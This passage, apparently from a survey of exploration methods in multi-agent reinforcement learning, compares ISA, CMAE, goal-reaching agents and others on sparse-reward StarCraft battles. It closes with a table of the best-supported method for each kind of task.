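With rewards only for winning and losing, ISA learned battles of three marines against three, eight against eight, and two stalkers against a spine crawler. In the last battle, it did 56% better after 1.6 million steps than the strongest of its competitors, which included CMAE. A version of ISA that counted every component failed to learn, and CMAE similarly did much worse when it chose its goals by counting full states. However, ISA trains its agents with IPPO, in which each agent learns its policy independently, while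 CMAE uses QMIX, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of how they count.

ISA could have trouble with the heavy box. Agents that act at random almost never move it, so their measured influence on its position would be close to zero, and ISA would leave out the one component that matters. By contrast, shooting at an enemy lowers its health even when no teammate helps.

*TABX* (2026) introduces a fast battle simulator and uses it to independently test random network distillation, a novelty bonus, by adding it to MAPPO and computing it on the global state. On pingpong, a sparse task, agents with the bonus began to win regularly after 15 million steps and later learned the best strategy. On encirclement, another sparse task, the bonus sped up early progress, but results varied a lot between runs, and plain MAPPO with a suitable amount of randomness reached a similar win rate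 after about 20 million steps. A global novelty bonus can thus determine whether agents succeed on one task but only save some time on another, even with the same learner and simulator.

### Is sparse StarCraft solved?

Methods that don't use counting have now solved several of the battles that earlier methods lost. The clearest example is 3s_vs_5z, where CMAE and every method compared with it won no battles in 2021. In 2025, the goal-reaching agents of Nimonkar and colleagues won 95% of these battles with a reward only for victory. Agents trained with FIM also learned to win, but their reward included a penalty for losing.

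The goal-reaching result used SMAX, a reimplementation of the StarCraft benchmark, and 50 million training steps, so it is not directly comparable with CMAE's results. The method did not depend on careful tuning, since it used nearly the same settings for every task. Its estimated probability of beating MAPPO on a randomly chosen SMAX battle is 94% when judged by each run's best win rate and 86% when judged by the final win rate.

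On SMACv2, the newer version of the benchmark with random units and positions, goal reaching did not always beat MAPPO. In their SMACv2 tests, Pan and colleagues based the main reward on the outcome, with a neutral or slightly negative reward for a draw. Such details make win rates hard to compare across papers.

ISA's experiments did not include 3s_vs_5z. A win there by a count-based method under a strict win-only reward would be new evidence, especially if the same study also ran goal reaching and FIM with the same simulator and number of steps.

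### The best evidence for each type of task

The table marks whether the evidence comes from a method's own designers or from an outside comparison.

| What the task demands | Method with the best evidence | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One simultaneous act, with a narrow view (foraging with three agents) | SMPE², which counts beliefs | Own designers (Kontogiannis and colleagues) |
| A search of a large grid, then joint loading | MAA2C; SMPE² scored higher in its designers' tests | Outside (*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*); own designers for SMPE² |
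| Foraging with a full view and some items that one agent can collect | COE with four million steps, MAA2C with 20 million | Own designers for COE; outside for MAA2C (Papoudakis and colleagues) |
| A long sequence of actions (warehouse) | HAPPO, CDS and MAPPO | Outside (*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*) |
| Division of labour (doors and switches) | CMAE if training has access to the global state, MACE if it does not | Own designers |
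| Several agents observing one point at once | Counterfactual rewards | Own designers (*Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*) |
| A long battle with a reward only for winning | Goal reaching, if the user can describe a win | Own designers (Nimonkar and colleagues) |
| A short battle with rewards only for winning or losing, and no description of a win | ISA, which counts what each agent can affect | Own designers (Han and colleagues) |
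| Coordination with penalties for failed attempts | Methods that learn mainly from better-than-expected results | Own designers |
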